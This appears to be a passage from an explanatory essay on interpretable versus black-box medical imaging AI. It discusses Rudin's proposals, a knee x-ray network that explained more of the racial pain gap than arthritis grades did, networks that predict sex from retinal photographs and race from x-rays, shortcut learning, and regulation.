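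Rudin considers a rule that would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would make developers of black boxes report how accurate interpretable models are. Neither rule would limit a network to the signs doctors already use. A prototype network could base its diagnosis on a patch of tissue that no textbook mentions, and doctors could look at the patch. Rudin also argues that an interpretable model might find the same hidden patterns that some people value black boxes for finding.

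### Evidence from use

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also distrust explanations of black boxes, but they recommend thorough testing, both where a model was developed and elsewhere. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to create trust, make decisions transparent or prevent bias when a doctor has to decide about one patient, and that testing is a more direct way to achieve these goals. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* likewise cautions against requiring explanations, because for a black box this currently means adding them afterwards.

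Some people go further and call a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because patients may die if hospitals choose a less accurate model. They point out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed otherwise. They conclude that a network needs no further justification once careful trials have shown that it is accurate.

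A well-known objection to this argument concerns a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their risk. Using the network to decide who could go home would have endangered them. The prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, so defenders of the argument can reply that the mistake would lie in using the network for a decision nobody had tested it on. But the example still supports interpretability, for a different reason. The hospital could not have seen this danger from a high accuracy score, whereas someone who could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have had a reason to ask why.

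The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a network's input changes with the scanner and how staff use it, so a successful trial in one hospital is weaker evidence that the network will work in another. Defenders of the argument accept much of this and want trials that compare the network with standard care and measure patients' health, approval only for the tested uses, and new checks as medical practice changes. Few of the networks in the preceding sections have come close to this standard.

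Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that a model's accuracy is not the same as its benefit to patients. Doctors have to act on the output, and a less accurate model that they understand may sometimes lead to better care. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it prevents a model from working in new settings or doctors from making good decisions with it. Researchers can measure both effects, at least in principle.

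### Pain that the arthritis grade misses

Knee x-rays are the best example of what a fixed list of signs could miss. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists give their knees the same arthritis grade. The cause might be outside the knee, such as stress. Or it might be something in the knee that the grading system, which Kellgren and Lawrence developed decades ago in white British populations, doesn't measure.

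Researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley used the same Osteoarthritis Initiative data as Koh and colleagues to train a network to predict patients' own pain scores. The scores run from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The network also learned to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other signs, but its pain prediction did not have to depend on them, just as a diagnosis does not have to depend on the signs a network lists beside it.

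The researchers then measured how much of the difference in pain remained between groups with equally severe arthritis. They fitted

pain = a + b × group + d × severity

in which b is the remaining gap. They did this once with the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity and once with the network's prediction, using 1,295 patients the network had not trained on.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap after adjusting for the grade | Gap after adjusting for the network's prediction |
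|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap, while the network's prediction accounted for 43% (95% confidence interval, 33% to 56%). The network did more than combine the 19 familiar signs in a better way. Together, those signs explained 73% of the variation in its predictions, but adjusting for them did not change the relationship between its predictions and actual pain.

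More worryingly, the network may have recognised which patients were Black and predicted more pain for them. Adjusting for its prediction would then shrink the racial gap even if the network had found nothing wrong in the knee. The network predicted pain better than the grade did both among Black patients and among other patients, so it must have used something besides race, but this does not show how much of the 43% came from race. In a more informative experiment, the researchers trained a network without any Black patients. It could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, yet it still reduced the gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grade did, on average. The additional reduction could come from signs that are more common in Black patients' knees, or partly from recognising race.

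The result also held when the researchers trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth. On average, its predictions accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those for whom the network predicted worse pain were more likely to have severe pain later.

These findings could affect treatment, since patients with higher grades are more likely to receive a new knee. If surgeons judged severity by the network's prediction instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. The researchers call this analysis speculative, because they did not observe how surgeons decide.

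Stanford's institute for AI, HAI, overstates the study by presenting it as a definitive answer. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and all the patients came from one American research project. The researchers also could not establish which features of the knee the network used. Covering parts of the image suggested only that these features were in or around the joint. Still, a bottleneck model limited to the radiologists' signs would have lost much of what made the network useful.

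### Sex in a photograph of the retina

Researchers have spent longer trying to name the cue behind a 2018 result, in which a network predicted patients' sex from colour photographs of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) noted that nobody had yet replicated it. The paper was a response to one by Yamashita and others, who had looked for differences between the sexes that people could use too.

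Korot, Pontikos and colleagues then trained another network for the task in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, it was right for 86.5% of photographs from its own source and 78.6% of photographs from elsewhere. The cue therefore still worked on new data, though less well. The fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision, seemed important to this network, while another network with the same task seemed to rely on the optic disc. Even if both findings are correct, they identify only locations, and the two networks may have learned different cues.

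Later researchers combined measurable properties of the photographs, such as colour, into a "fundus sex index". *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* compares the problem to chess, where programs find the best moves and professional players have to work out why those moves are good. An index like this can establish that men's and women's retinas differ in certain ways, but not that the network uses those differences. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still calls the features behind the network's predictions elusive.

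Clinics don't need a network to find out a patient's sex, so relying on an unidentified cue does little harm here. The example is useful because researchers could check the network's answers against the patients' records, and so confirm that the photographs contained the information long before anyone could say where it was.

### Race in x-rays

A network can also find information that nobody wants it to use. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. Radiologists generally consider it almost impossible to tell a patient's race from an x-ray. On chest x-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the hospital and the racial group.

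Gichoya and colleagues tested many possible explanations for how networks predict race from x-rays, but could not isolate any feature that was responsible. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which include bone, hardly affected the networks' performance. In most cases the networks could predict race from one ninth of the image. They also succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were x-rays.

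*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) suggests that part of the cue comes from how x-rays are taken and processed, and reports that correcting for this made networks miss less disease in underserved groups. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes the differences between two sets of x-rays in words, attributes the recognition of race largely to non-biological causes, but networks may not use the differences it describes. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could recognise race even when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, so differences between hospitals cannot be the whole explanation.

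These networks were trained to recognise race, so they do not show that diagnostic networks use it. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues came closer to showing this in their 2021 preprint, *Reading Race*. They fitted a probe for race to a network trained to detect disease and obtained an AUC of 0.86, which is evidence that the network encoded race. Later work found that networks trained to detect a single disease encoded race about as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs, so learning to detect the disease had apparently added little. The 2022 paper's claim that models "appear to make use of this capability" goes beyond its experiments, which established no new differences in how well models diagnose each group. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports later research at MIT in which diagnostic models did seem to use race, sex and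 age as shortcuts.

This could harm patients. Suppose a disease affects 20% of each of two groups, but doctors diagnose it in 20% of one group and only 10% of the other. A network trained on those diagnoses lowers its loss by recognising the second group and giving its members lower scores. It would also do well in tests at other hospitals if doctors there overlook the same kinds of cases. Gichoya and colleagues point out that a radiologist checking the x-rays would not notice a network using race in this way, because radiologists cannot see race in them.

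### Telling a discovery from a shortcut

In all these cases the network found something that doctors do not normally look for. A network can be highly accurate on patients like those it was trained on whether such a cue is a new sign of disease, a trace of the equipment or a sign of who the patient is. Testing at new hospitals can expose a trace of the equipment, as it did for the COVID-19 detectors, but not a cue that is equally misleading everywhere, such as a chest drain or membership of a group that doctors everywhere underdiagnose.

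A biological explanation can help with the remaining cases. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. Predictions of age and sex worked across institutions, and doctors already know that the heart changes with age and differs between men and women. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not work as well across institutions, and standard measurements of the heart hardly differ by race. The researchers concluded that the networks were probably predicting race through other characteristics of the patients.

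Researchers can narrow down where a cue comes from by changing the images. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, networks recognised race in MRI scans of the heart. Removing the heart from the images did not stop them, but cropping the images tightly around the heart made them do worse. Most of the information therefore lay outside the heart, for instance in the fat under the skin or in image artefacts. There is little reason for a network that assesses the heart to use this information.

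The knee network has passed some of these tests. Its predictions worked at new sites, were related to later pain, and did not depend only on race, income or education. Nobody has yet altered one feature of a knee x-ray to see whether the predicted pain changes, or linked the predictions to a particular change in the tissue. MRI scores, available for 22% of the observations, explained less of the pain than the network did. X-raying the same knees on two machines would be a simple further test, because a prediction that changed with the machine could not come entirely from the knee.

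### Grades and outcomes

The case for requiring familiar signs depends on what the label means. An arthritis grade summarizes spurs, narrowing and the other signs in its definition. A network that assigned grade 3 from bone texture might agree with radiologists in most patients, but it would be wrong whenever the texture and the defining signs indicated different grades. A developer who sells a network as a measure of this grade should therefore have to show that it responds to those signs.

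Whether a patient has pain or cancer does not depend on the radiologist's list in this way. A biopsy can confirm a melanoma that has none of the signs in the seven-point checklist, and patients can be in pain with an arthritis grade of 0. The familiar signs are useful because they have helped doctors predict the outcome, and a new sign could predict it better. A network required to use only the familiar signs would miss what they miss. The knee study suggests that this matters most for patients for whom those signs work poorly.

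Familiar signs still have a practical advantage, because a doctor can weigh them against other facts about the patient. A radiologist who knows that a network relied on a bone spur can discount the result if an old injury explains the spur. Rudin makes a similar point about judges, who may know something about a case that a risk score leaves out but cannot tell how to combine that knowledge with the score. A doctor cannot correct for an unfamiliar cue until someone finds out what it is.

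### What regulators require

Regulators have not gone as far as Rudin proposes. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* notes that many of the AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared or approved are black boxes. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but it does not require a network to use the signs that doctors use. The EU's data protection law limits decisions made entirely by machines, and people often read it as giving patients a right to an explanation. Rudin observes that it is unclear whether the explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

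Experts still disagree about whether rules should demand explanations. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanation methods against critics who consider them too unreliable to include in guidelines and standards. If a rule accepts any explanation that doctors find convincing, a developer could satisfy the rule with a heat map that hardly depends on the network.
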